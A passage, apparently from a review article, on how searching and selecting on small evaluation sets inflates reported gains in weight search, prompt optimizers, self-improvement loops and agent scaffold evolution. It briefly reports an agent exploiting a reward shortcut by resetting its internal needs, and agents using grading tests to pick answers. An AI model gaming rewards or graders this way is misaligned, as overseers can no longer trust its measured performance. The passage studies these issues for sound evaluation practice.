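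The search helped more where the original model was weak. On Countdown, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 12.5% with one answer, 24.9% with 50 votes and 33.2% with RandOpt. A vote can't help much if wrong answers are more common than right ones, but selection can remove some of the worst voters. The gain doesn't require specialists in the surrounding weights, though, since random token preferences reached 40.4%. Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of random change in 22 of the 28 pairs of a model and a task.

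### Format fixes and better reasoning

A real gain on test questions can come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Gan and Isola examined RandOpt's answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The checker accepted an answer only if it came after a particular marker. Of RandOpt's 86.7% accuracy, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions the original model had got wrong, and RandOpt lost 0.7 points on questions the original model had got right.

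These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker. In Gan and Isola's main results it scored 79.8%, presumably with more lenient checking, so the measured gain could be 31 or 7 points depending on the baseline. Format fixes are useful when another program has to read the answers, but a clearer instruction or a more forgiving checker might achieve the same thing with much less computation. GRPO's gain also came largely from format fixes, so the problem isn't specific to random search.

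The chemistry task has a similar problem. Dufour and colleagues point out that always choosing the most common reaction type scores 31.9%. RandOpt raised two of the Qwen models from 6.3% and 7.0% to exactly 31.9%. Testing on new questions doesn't remove this kind of gain, because the new questions have the same most common answer.

### Do small test sets inflate the density of good weights?

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random change raises the score by at least a margin m. Noise in a test can raise a model's score by m or more even when its true accuracy hasn't changed.

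Noise is more likely to produce a large apparent gain when there are fewer questions. Suppose a changed model has the same true accuracy as the original, but exactly one of them is right on 20% of questions. On 200 questions, the changed model would appear at least 5 points better about 7% of the time. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions, this would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. Gan and Isola report in their appendix that they chose models on 200 training questions and evaluated them on full test sets. If the density figures also come from the full test sets, noise can't explain much of the density at a margin of 5 points on GSM8K.

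A margin of zero, which counts every changed model that matches or beats the original, is less reliable than a larger margin. Gan and Isola tested 500 randomly changed models and report that the share matching or beating the original rose with model size, from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. But they compare all 500 with a single score for the original model. If the original were no different from a typical changed model, its rank among them would be random, and the share would reach 64% or more about 36% of the time. Testing more changed models wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because the original's score would still have the same error.

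The trend with model size is too large to dismiss as luck, but much of it could arise because random changes damage small models more. The density of improving changes could rise from 0% to 50% just because the changes stop doing harm. A high density can also go with a small typical gain. When Dufour and colleagues changed single components of OLMo, for most components between 92% and 98% of the resulting models beat the original on the 200 selection questions. Yet random changes to all the weights raised average accuracy on held-out questions by only 1.7 points.

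### Searching harder for one good model

Cendra and colleagues wanted to find one good model and so avoid the extra computation that voting requires. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next candidate. To make this practical, they restricted the search to 64 random directions in the space of weights. They scored 200 candidates per run, each on 200 questions.

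The table compares this with RandOpt using 1,000 candidates. It shows the average gains over the original Qwen2.5 model in percentage points, with one answer per question:

| Task and model size | Bayesian: selection gain | Bayesian: test gain | RandOpt: selection gain | RandOpt: test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 12.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 15.6 | 2.9 | 13.6 | 2.4 |
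| Countdown, 3B | 19.8 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 5.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 12.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| MATH-500, 0.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | – | – |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.3 | −1.2 |

Averaged over the seven settings, Bayesian optimization gained 11.3 points on the selection questions and 2.8 on the test, so about a quarter of the gain carried over. It still matched or beat RandOpt on the test with a fifth of the candidates in every setting where both have results, except on the smaller GSM8K model, where it scored 0.1 points lower.

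A guided search can produce more inflation than the number of candidates suggests. On Countdown with the 3-billion-parameter model, RandOpt with 200 candidates chose models whose selection scores exceeded their test scores by 6.6 points on average. Luck alone would produce a gap of about 7 points among 200 equally good models with independent errors. Bayesian optimization with the same number of candidates had a gap of 12.6 points, compared with about 8 expected from luck. Its candidates aren't independent, because it uses earlier scores to choose later ones. All the scores come from the same selection questions, so if a direction happens to suit those questions, the search can go further in it.

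On MATH-500, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Bayesian optimization and RandOpt with 1,000 candidates had the highest selection scores (63.8% and 63.3%) but the lowest test scores (40.4% and 39.8%), below the original model's 41.0%. Two weaker searches with 200 candidates each had selection scores of 61.8% and test scores of 41.8% and 42.2%. The differences in test scores are smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't prove that searching harder makes the model worse, but higher selection scores brought no visible benefit here.

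Combining 20 votes still raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least 11 points, even though the models were individually no better than the original. All four searches scored between 52.0% and 53.6%, so the choice of search made little difference.

Cendra and colleagues also tested all 200 candidates from one GSM8K run on validation and test questions. In the lower three quarters of the ranking, candidates with higher selection scores were also more accurate on both sets. Near the top, the selection score rose from about 80% to 88%, while validation accuracy stayed near 79% and test accuracy near 68%. The gap between selection and validation scores grew from about one point for the worst candidates to eight for the best. A difference in difficulty doesn't explain this growth, because both sets of questions came from the same pool.

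A larger selection set reduced the problem. With 1,000 selection questions instead of 200, the worst of nine GSM8K runs improved from 68.2% to 70.6% and the best from 71.0% to 73.5%. A team could use the larger set without generating more answers by trying fewer candidates, since scoring 200 candidates on 1,000 questions takes 200,000 answers, the same as scoring 1,000 candidates on 200.

Cendra and colleagues also tried choosing the model with the highest posterior mean instead of the highest observed score. The posterior mean is the statistical model's estimate of a candidate's true score, based on its observed score and those of similar candidates. If a candidate scores far above similar ones, its estimate is lower than its observed score. Together with a search rule that allows for noise, this raised the worst of nine runs to 71% without lowering the best. Cendra and colleagues didn't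 test the two changes separately, so the posterior mean may account for only part of the improvement.

One exceptional run also raises the average on Countdown for the 3-billion-parameter model. That run scored 34.5% on the test, which confirms that it found a good model, but later searches did not find that model again. The other nine runs averaged 18.1%, slightly below RandOpt's 18.9% with 1,000 candidates.

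### Testing winning reward functions on fresh seeds

The same statistical problem arises when a search chooses a reward function for training a model. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards that help an agent learn to solve small grid-world puzzles. Each candidate reward consisted of 12 numbers that determined how much the agent got for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, or opening a door. Random seeds affect how well each agent learns, so a reward can look good because its training runs had favorable seeds.

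Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that concentrates new candidates around earlier successes. Each tried 120 rewards and scored them on two tasks, with three training runs per task. The score averages the agent's success rate over training. Metoyer then retested the top three rewards from each search with ten fresh seeds per task:

| Search | Candidate | Search score | Score on fresh seeds |
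|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell, as the winner's curse predicts. The scores of all three random-search finalists rose, even though they were the top three of 120 and selection should have inflated their initial scores too.

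Random search might be expected to produce less inflation than CMA-ES, because luck matters most when candidates have similar rewards. CMA-ES produced many similar, fairly good rewards, while most random candidates were much worse than the finalists. This could explain a smaller fall in reward on the retest, but not a rise. Metoyer suggests that the sets of seeds may have differed in difficulty. All ten candidates in a CMA-ES generation or random-search batch shared the same seeds, so an easy set could raise the rewards of the whole group, and two of the CMA-ES finalists appear to come from the same generation. The two searches also used different fresh seeds for the retest.

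Metoyer used the retest to choose candidates 113 and 57, so the retest scores are selection scores too. A final evaluation tested both rewards on another 20 seeds per task, this time using the same seeds for both. Averaged over the two original tasks, candidate 113 scored 0.593 and candidate 57 scored 0.581. The CMA-ES winner scored 0.099 lower than in the original search, and the random-search winner scored 0.030 lower. The spread between seeds implies a standard error of about 0.06 for the CMA-ES winner's search score and 0.04 for the random-search winner's. Both scores fell, as the winner's curse predicts, but two winners are too few to measure the size of the effect.

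Candidate 113 still did better than candidate 57 on a third task that neither search had used, scoring 0.457 against 0.298. But Metoyer retrained agents on one of the original tasks with a new action that let them collect reward by resetting their internal needs. With candidate 113 as the reward, the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Testing on fresh seeds could not have revealed this weakness, because the action did not exist during the search or the retest.

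## Prompt optimizers and self-improvement loops

Unlike random changes to a model's weights, a prompt search can take the model's mistakes into account, because a language model can read the failed answers and write a new instruction. Most prompt optimizers and self-improvement loops repeatedly propose a change, score it on the same small set of questions each time, and keep it if it scores higher than the current version.

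Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens if no proposal is better than the starting system and the errors in the scores are independent. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting system by luck, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes among N proposals is therefore

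1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

or about four for 99 proposals. By then the final score is on average 2.5 standard errors above the starting score. With 16 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, that is an apparent gain of about 31 points, or less if the proposals share some of their error.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the effect in complete runs. In their main study, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters both answered the questions and rewrote its own instruction. Each run had 20 rounds:

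1. The model sees the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong.
2. It writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. The loop scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions.
4. If the best version scores higher than the current instruction, it replaces it.

The rule in step 4 is called greedy acceptance. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents) and GSM8K. Every run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses and tests before the first run and used eight random seeds for each combination of model, task, rule and set size. They took the failed questions from a separate pool, so a larger selection set couldn't help the model write better instructions. The held-out scores came from another 600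 questions.

The table shows the final instruction's average inflation and held-out gain under greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 64 | Inflation, 256 | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 64 | Held-out gain, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
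| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions raised their selection scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

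A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. The better results on TREC took 16 times as many scored answers, so they don't show that a large set is the best use of a fixed budget.

On TREC, between 75% and 100% of first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. Most later rewrites were harmful, with average effects between −0.2 and −13.5 points depending on the setting. Over the four settings, 19 of the 69 changes accepted by the loops with 16 questions lowered held-out accuracy, as did 49 of the 150 accepted by the loops with 256 questions. The larger set mainly reduced the worst changes, as the share of accepted changes that lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points fell from 19% to 11%. Smaller losses are hard to tell from noise, even with 600 held-out questions.

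A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, made nearly all its progress in the first round. Hu and Tang therefore restarted it from an instruction that one of its own earlier runs had produced. Over eight seeds with 16 selection questions, the selection score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 questions, the selection score rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points and held-out accuracy by 4.6 and 2.0. A small selection set is thus most misleading when the starting instruction is already good, because there is little real improvement left to find and most of the measured gain is luck.

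### Validation scores in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one, runs it on a few training questions, and has a language model write a revision based on what went wrong. If the revision does better on those questions, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions at the start (16 in these experiments) and uses Bayesian optimization to decide which to score.

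Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and MIPROv2 had 24 trials, each on the full validation set. These are the average gains over five seeds, in percentage points:

| Optimizer and task | Validation gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Validation gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
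|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The paper that introduced GEPA reports accuracy on separate test sets, so none of this implies that its published gains are inflated. The problem arises when someone runs the optimizer and treats the validation gain as the result. Some researchers do something similar. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% tested the result on tasks the loop had not used for selection. In a random sample coded by a person, the share was 45%.

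The larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain on TREC but made no difference to GEPA's, probably because their budgets worked differently. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, so the larger set improved its choice but required 16 times as many scored answers. GEPA had the same number of scored answers in both cases, which allowed about 40 attempts at a revision with 16 validation questions but only three to five with 256. The extra attempts made up for the smaller set's less accurate scores.

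More search didn't help GEPA much beyond that point. In new runs with 2,250 scored answers and 16 validation questions, the pool grew to 91 prompts, and the gain on TREC was 45.0 points in validation and 18.5 held-out. With 256 validation questions and the same budget, the pool grew to only nine prompts, and the gain was 17.0 points in validation and 19.0 held-out.

The normal model underestimates this effect. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the model predicts from pool size, probably because prompts had to pass earlier comparisons to enter the pool.

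The starting prompt's score can also be badly off. On the 16-question TREC sets, it ranged from 30 points below the held-out score to 7 points above it. The scores of MIPROv2's final prompts were inflated by an average of only 0.2 points on those sets, but their gains were overstated by 5.5 points because the starting prompt had scored too low. With only five small validation sets, such errors can't be expected to average out.

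### Fresh questions, reused questions and lock-in

When a loop reuses the same questions in every round, any luck in the current instruction's score persists, whereas drawing new questions would require scoring the instruction again and remove that luck. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% became the current one by getting 12 of 16 questions right. A rewrite now needs at least 13 correct answers to replace it. Assuming that the two instructions' errors are independent, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% would replace it about 13% of the time, and one with 55% about 3% of the time. If both instructions were scored on 16 new questions, the chances would be about 54% and 32%.

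Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. A lucky incumbent blocks real improvements, but it blocks a larger share of harmful changes. If four out of five rewrites in the example were of the worse kind, improvements would make up about 30% of accepted changes with fresh questions and about 54% with reused ones.

Their data are consistent with lock-in. With 16 questions, changes accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted by the normal model after accounting for the acceptance rule. Later changes were compared with an instruction that the loop had already selected on the same questions. Those that were accepted overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 expected on fresh questions. The current instruction's total inflation still grew with each lucky acceptance, and by rounds 11 to 20 it had risen 13.6 points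 from its starting level.

Hu and Tang tried fresh questions in one setting, TREC with 64 questions. Over three seeds, the loops with fresh questions accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for the loops without them, but had a smaller held-out gain (14.4 points compared with 21.3). This is weak evidence because there were only three seeds and the loops with fresh questions also produced fewer usable rewrites per round.

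It is also unclear how many real improvements lock-in prevents. In the late rounds of the exploratory runs, 14% of rewrites had held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points, and the loops accepted almost none of them. But gains that small could be noise in the held-out scores.

### Stricter acceptance rules

One remedy is to require more evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) does this with a test based on betting. The test starts with a stake of 1 and compares the old and new prompts only on questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. The stake grows by half each time the new prompt is correct and falls by half each time the old one is. The loop accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20.

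If the new prompt is no better, these bets are fair at best, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The loop can therefore stop as soon as the result is clear without weakening the guarantee. Reaching 20 takes at least eight wins with no losses, or ten with one loss. Shawn makes clear that the 5% limit applies to each proposal, not to the whole run. Over 20 useless proposals with independent errors, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%.

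Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused questions and checked every accepted change on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve accuracy on the other questions. PACE accepted only the large improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules produced the same gain of 57 points.

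In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no improvement, while PACE made fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under greedy acceptance. A high rate of false changes doesn't always mean a worse system, though, because changes with no measured effect also count as false. All of the largest model's accepted changes counted as false, but it lost no accuracy.

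Hu and Tang's loops on TREC had several moderate improvements to find, and there strict rules did badly. With 16 questions, they compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives:

- McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.
- Select-then-confirm, which chooses the best rewrite on half the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half, ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average over all four settings.
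- A Bayesian rule, which used earlier pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, ended 2.1 points below.

The last two differences are not statistically significant, but neither rule showed any sign of an overall benefit.

The same Bayesian rule did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. PACE raised accuracy by only 0.02, because 16 questions rarely produce enough wins for PACE to accept anything.

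Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared in whole runs. In the single decisions, the greedy rule accepted a rewrite 44% of the time and the Bayesian rule 8% of the time. In the whole runs with 16 questions, the greedy rule accepted a rewrite in only 69 of 640 rounds, or 11%. An incumbent with a luckily high score may have made the greedy rule nearly as strict as the Bayesian one. The comparison is rough because the single decisions used rewrites from other runs.

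None of these rules fully accounts for proposals that adapt to the questions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, list three sources of false improvements: choosing the best of several candidates, testing many times, and basing new candidates on earlier results from the same questions. Their method, REUSE, limits the third by telling the proposer only which candidate, if any, the loop accepted. After p acceptances, with K candidates per round, the number of histories that could have led to round t is

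C(t − 1, p) × K^p,

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an acceptance. REUSE divides a fixed error budget among all the comparisons that these histories could produce. With a budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted in the entire run is a real improvement.

That guarantee takes a lot of data. With four candidates per round and half the budget going to the acceptance test, a candidate needs ten wins and no losses even in the first round, which is hardly possible with 16 questions. Now suppose there are eight candidates per round, five earlier acceptances, and two systems that differ on 10% of questions. By round 100, REUSE can reliably detect only gains above about 7 points with 2,000 questions, or about 3 points with 10,000.

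Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on selection sets of those two sizes. A language model spent 200 rounds modifying a program that classifies forest cover. REUSE accepted no false improvements, whereas up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules were false improvements. REUSE's final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives, so strict acceptance made almost no difference to accuracy with thousands of test items. With only 16 questions, as in Hu and Tang's results, a strict rule rejects most real improvements along with the false ones.

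### Correcting the reported gain

A loop can keep greedy acceptance and correct only the gain it reports, for example by shrinkage. Hu and Tang used each loop's own records to estimate the reliability of its scores, then multiplied each accepted rewrite's lead over the other rewrites in its round by that estimate. This requires no extra answers.

The other way is an audit, which scores the starting instruction and the current one on questions the loop has never used for selection. Hu and Tang compared the two methods on 151 runs with 16 selection questions, where the true gain averaged 6.2 points. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

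| Estimate of the gain | Extra answers | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement, but partly because errors in different settings cancelled out. The average error in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The correction was too strong on TREC, where the first accepted changes brought large real gains, and too weak on Banking77 and GSM8K. Shrinkage works on differences between rewrites in the same round, so it can't remove an error that affects all of them equally.

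The 64-question audit took 128 answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop used to score rewrites. Using 64 questions for selection instead would have taken another 3,840 answers, and the selection gain would still have had a typical error of 9.0 points. The larger selection set may find a better instruction, but it is an inefficient way to get an accurate estimate. SIREN, a statistical method for reporting results after a search that reuses its benchmark, also relies on held-out questions.

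A 64-question audit has a typical error of 5.7 points, nearly as large as the average gain, so it can't show whether a typical run worked. It is more useful for estimating the average gain over many runs. Measuring a gain of a few points in a single run would require a few hundred untouched questions.

### When a validation gain becomes a test loss

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compares validation and test gains for two optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt edits a "skill", a document of advice that the model reads along with the prompt, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. The paper tests both optimizers on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The test sets had 500 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs, and 250 from MATH-500.

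| Model and task | Optimizer | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | GEPA | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | GEPA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 15.6 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | GEPA | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | GEPA | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 3.6 |

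*Gains in percentage points. GEPA's validation score also counts answer format and completed calls, so only the direction of its two gains is comparable.*

For DeepSeek, Giummarra and colleagues simulated how large a validation gain luck alone would produce. They took the per-question differences between the selected and starting versions, subtracted the average difference, and flipped signs at random. They simulated as many candidates as the optimizer had tried and kept the best one. On MATH-500, SkillOpt's gain of 6.0 points was slightly below the median simulated gain of 6.2 points, and it almost vanished on the test. GEPA's gain was also 6.0 points, but this was above the 95th percentile of its simulated gains, 4.9 points, and it carried over to the test. GEPA had tried three candidates on a validation set of 100 questions, while SkillOpt had tried 20 on a set of 50.

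The largest reversal, SkillOpt's on HotpotQA with Qwen, probably has a different cause. The selected skill scored 0.776 in validation and 0.789 on the test, so its own score wasn't inflated. But the starting skill scored only 0.620 in validation, while the test baseline scored 0.822. A 20-point gap on 100 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test baseline used the plain prompt without any skill document, so the selected skill may have recovered accuracy lost to SkillOpt's own format. A held-out test of the starting skill in that format would settle this. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because in an earlier complete run of the same experiment, SkillOpt found a different skill that scored only 0.3 points below the baseline.

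As with the random weight changes, a test gain can come mostly from making answers easier to score. On DeepSeek's MATH-500 test, GEPA's prompt fixed 18 answers and broke four. In 12 of the 18, the model had reached its output limit under the original prompt without producing a readable final answer. In the other six, the original answer was equivalent to the correct one, but the checker rejected its format. Finishing those 12 answers within the limit is useful to a user, but changing the format of the other six may not be.

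### Problems that a model seems to learn

Some self-improvement studies track which problems a model gains and loses instead of its average score. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan et al., 2026) shows that this can produce apparent gains without any training. An unchanged Qwen3-8B was evaluated twice on 200 problems from MATH-500, with one answer per problem at temperature 0. It appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of the changes came from how the server batched requests, which also makes judges' scores vary at temperature 0.

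Another common statistic counts problems that the original model never solved in a fixed number of attempts but the trained model solved at least once. The original model failed all 128 attempts on 25 of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In a second evaluation, the same model solved seven of those 25, an apparent expansion of 28% without any training.

Picking the lowest-scoring problems also selects on noise, but in the opposite direction, because some of them scored low only by chance. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts.

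All seven successes had been single lucky answers, so requiring two correct answers seemed to solve the problem. A single comparison suggested that the apparent expansion under this stricter rule was zero, but when Xu and colleagues made 110 comparisons among 11 evaluations of the unchanged model, it averaged 5.8%. They therefore pooled all 11 evaluations, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem for a significant rise. When they held out each evaluation of the unchanged model in turn and treated it as the trained model's, they found no improvements in any of the 11 cases.

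By this test, training on a stronger model's answers led to significant improvement on 33 to 37 of the 60 problems, depending on the seed. When the model trained on its own answers, filtered by majority vote, the counts were 19, 4 and 4. On the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, training on the stronger model's answers improved results for 8 to 11, while the self-training methods improved results for at most two. Only ten of those 22 problems had no successes in the 1,408 attempts, which is too few to show whether either kind of training lets a model solve problems it previously could not.

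Some of the losses were also real. On a set of 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, self-training on answers checked against the known solutions raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it had originally solved more than half the time. An unchanged model evaluated the same number of times typically appeared to lose eight problems.

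## Agent scaffolds and automated alignment research at matched budgets

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results. Its scaffold, also called a harness, supplies the instructions, tools and memory, and sets the rules for when the model continues or stops.

Automatic searches revise scaffolds much as self-improvement loops revise prompts. A second agent, often the same model, reads records of past attempts, looks for the causes of failure and edits the scaffold's code. The search then runs the new version on the tasks and repeats. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) notes that a single task can take tens of minutes, so testing can take up most of the search's time.

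The testing also gives the search many attempts at the same tasks. If the search's final score is higher than a single attempt would get, the extra attempts may be the reason, and the new scaffold may be no better than the old one.

### Four ways to use five attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave four methods the same budget of five attempts per task:

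- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original scaffold and picks one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, and the model sees a summary of the previous attempt each time.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks once, revises the scaffold they share, and continues until it has tried five scaffolds.
- Harness scaling also revises the scaffold between attempts, but separately for each task.

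The tasks were the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents solve at a computer's command line, for example by compiling a program or recovering a damaged database. Every method started from a minimal scaffold whose only tool ran shell commands. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each, both with and without access to the unit tests that grade each task. These are the average percentages of tasks solved:

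| Method | Without tests | With tests, first answer | With tests, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling relied on the model to judge its own attempts, and harness evolution used its last scaffold. This is the fairer of the two comparisons because neither method had outside information about which attempts had succeeded. Parallel sampling scored 4.9 points higher.

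With only 89 tasks, a score of 70% has a standard error of 4.9 points. Comparing methods on the same tasks removes some of that noise. If two methods get different results on a fifth of the tasks, their difference has a standard error of 4.7 points in one run, or 1.9 points averaged over six independent runs. The six runs here shared their tasks, so the true standard error is probably higher than 1.9 points. Parallel sampling's lead is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the 0.8-point loss from harness evolution could easily be chance. With GPT-5.4 mini, the unchanged original scaffold scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other.

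### Using the grader to choose the answer

With tests, parallel sampling leads harness evolution by 12.3 points on the first-answer measure, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. But parallel sampling ran the tests on all five attempts and returned one that passed. Its "first answer" is therefore correct whenever any of the five is correct, so it has the same score in both columns. The paper's formula for this measure averages over all attempts, which would give parallel sampling about 68%, since each attempt is an ordinary one with the original scaffold.

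Harness evolution used the tests to choose a scaffold, but not to choose the answer to each task. When neither method uses the tests to choose answers, harness evolution leads by 69.7% to 67.6%. When both do, parallel sampling leads by 82.0% to 79.0%. Either difference could be due to chance, so these figures don't show that one approach is better.

The 82% is realistic for a programmer whose task comes with a complete test suite. A user without tests would get closer to 72.3%. Choosing with the tests gained 14.4 points, while choosing by the model's own judgement gained 4.1, or 28% as much. With Claude Opus 4.6, making ten attempts instead of five produced more correct answers, but the model didn't get better at recognizing them. The gain from choosing with the tests grew from 14.9 to 20.2 points, while the gain from the model's own judgement fell from 4.8 to 4.1.

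### Testing the scaffold on new tasks

A better scaffold is meant to help on every future task, so a test of harness evolution should measure how well the final scaffold does on tasks the search never used.

Wang and colleagues ran this test by splitting the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting scaffolds and 34 for the final score. The average score was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. Over two runs of 34 tasks, the gain and the loss each amount to about one task.

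The paper concludes that harness evolution overfits severely to the tasks it searches on, but its evidence for overfitting is weaker than that. The first-answer score had risen by only 2.1 points on those tasks, so the gain was overstated by only about 2 points.

The test could also have missed a useful improvement because, under the same assumption, the average difference on 34 tasks has a standard error of at least 3 points. The choice of scaffold was close to random, because a score on ten tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. Small validation sets cause the same problem in prompt search.

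The result also covers only one search method, Agentic Harness Engineering. Wang and colleagues turned off its online search for ready-made scaffolds so that any gain would come from the feedback. Their examples of memorized fixes, such as adding facts about a particular dataset to the instructions, come from harness scaling, which is designed to fit a single task. Harness evolution made more general edits, such as reminders to produce the required files early.

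### Where revising the scaffold helped

In games, harness scaling clearly beat sequential refinement. Wang and colleagues used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to discover the rules by playing. Letting the agent write notes, tools and skills for itself during each game raised the average score by about 80% over the same scaffold without these abilities, from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

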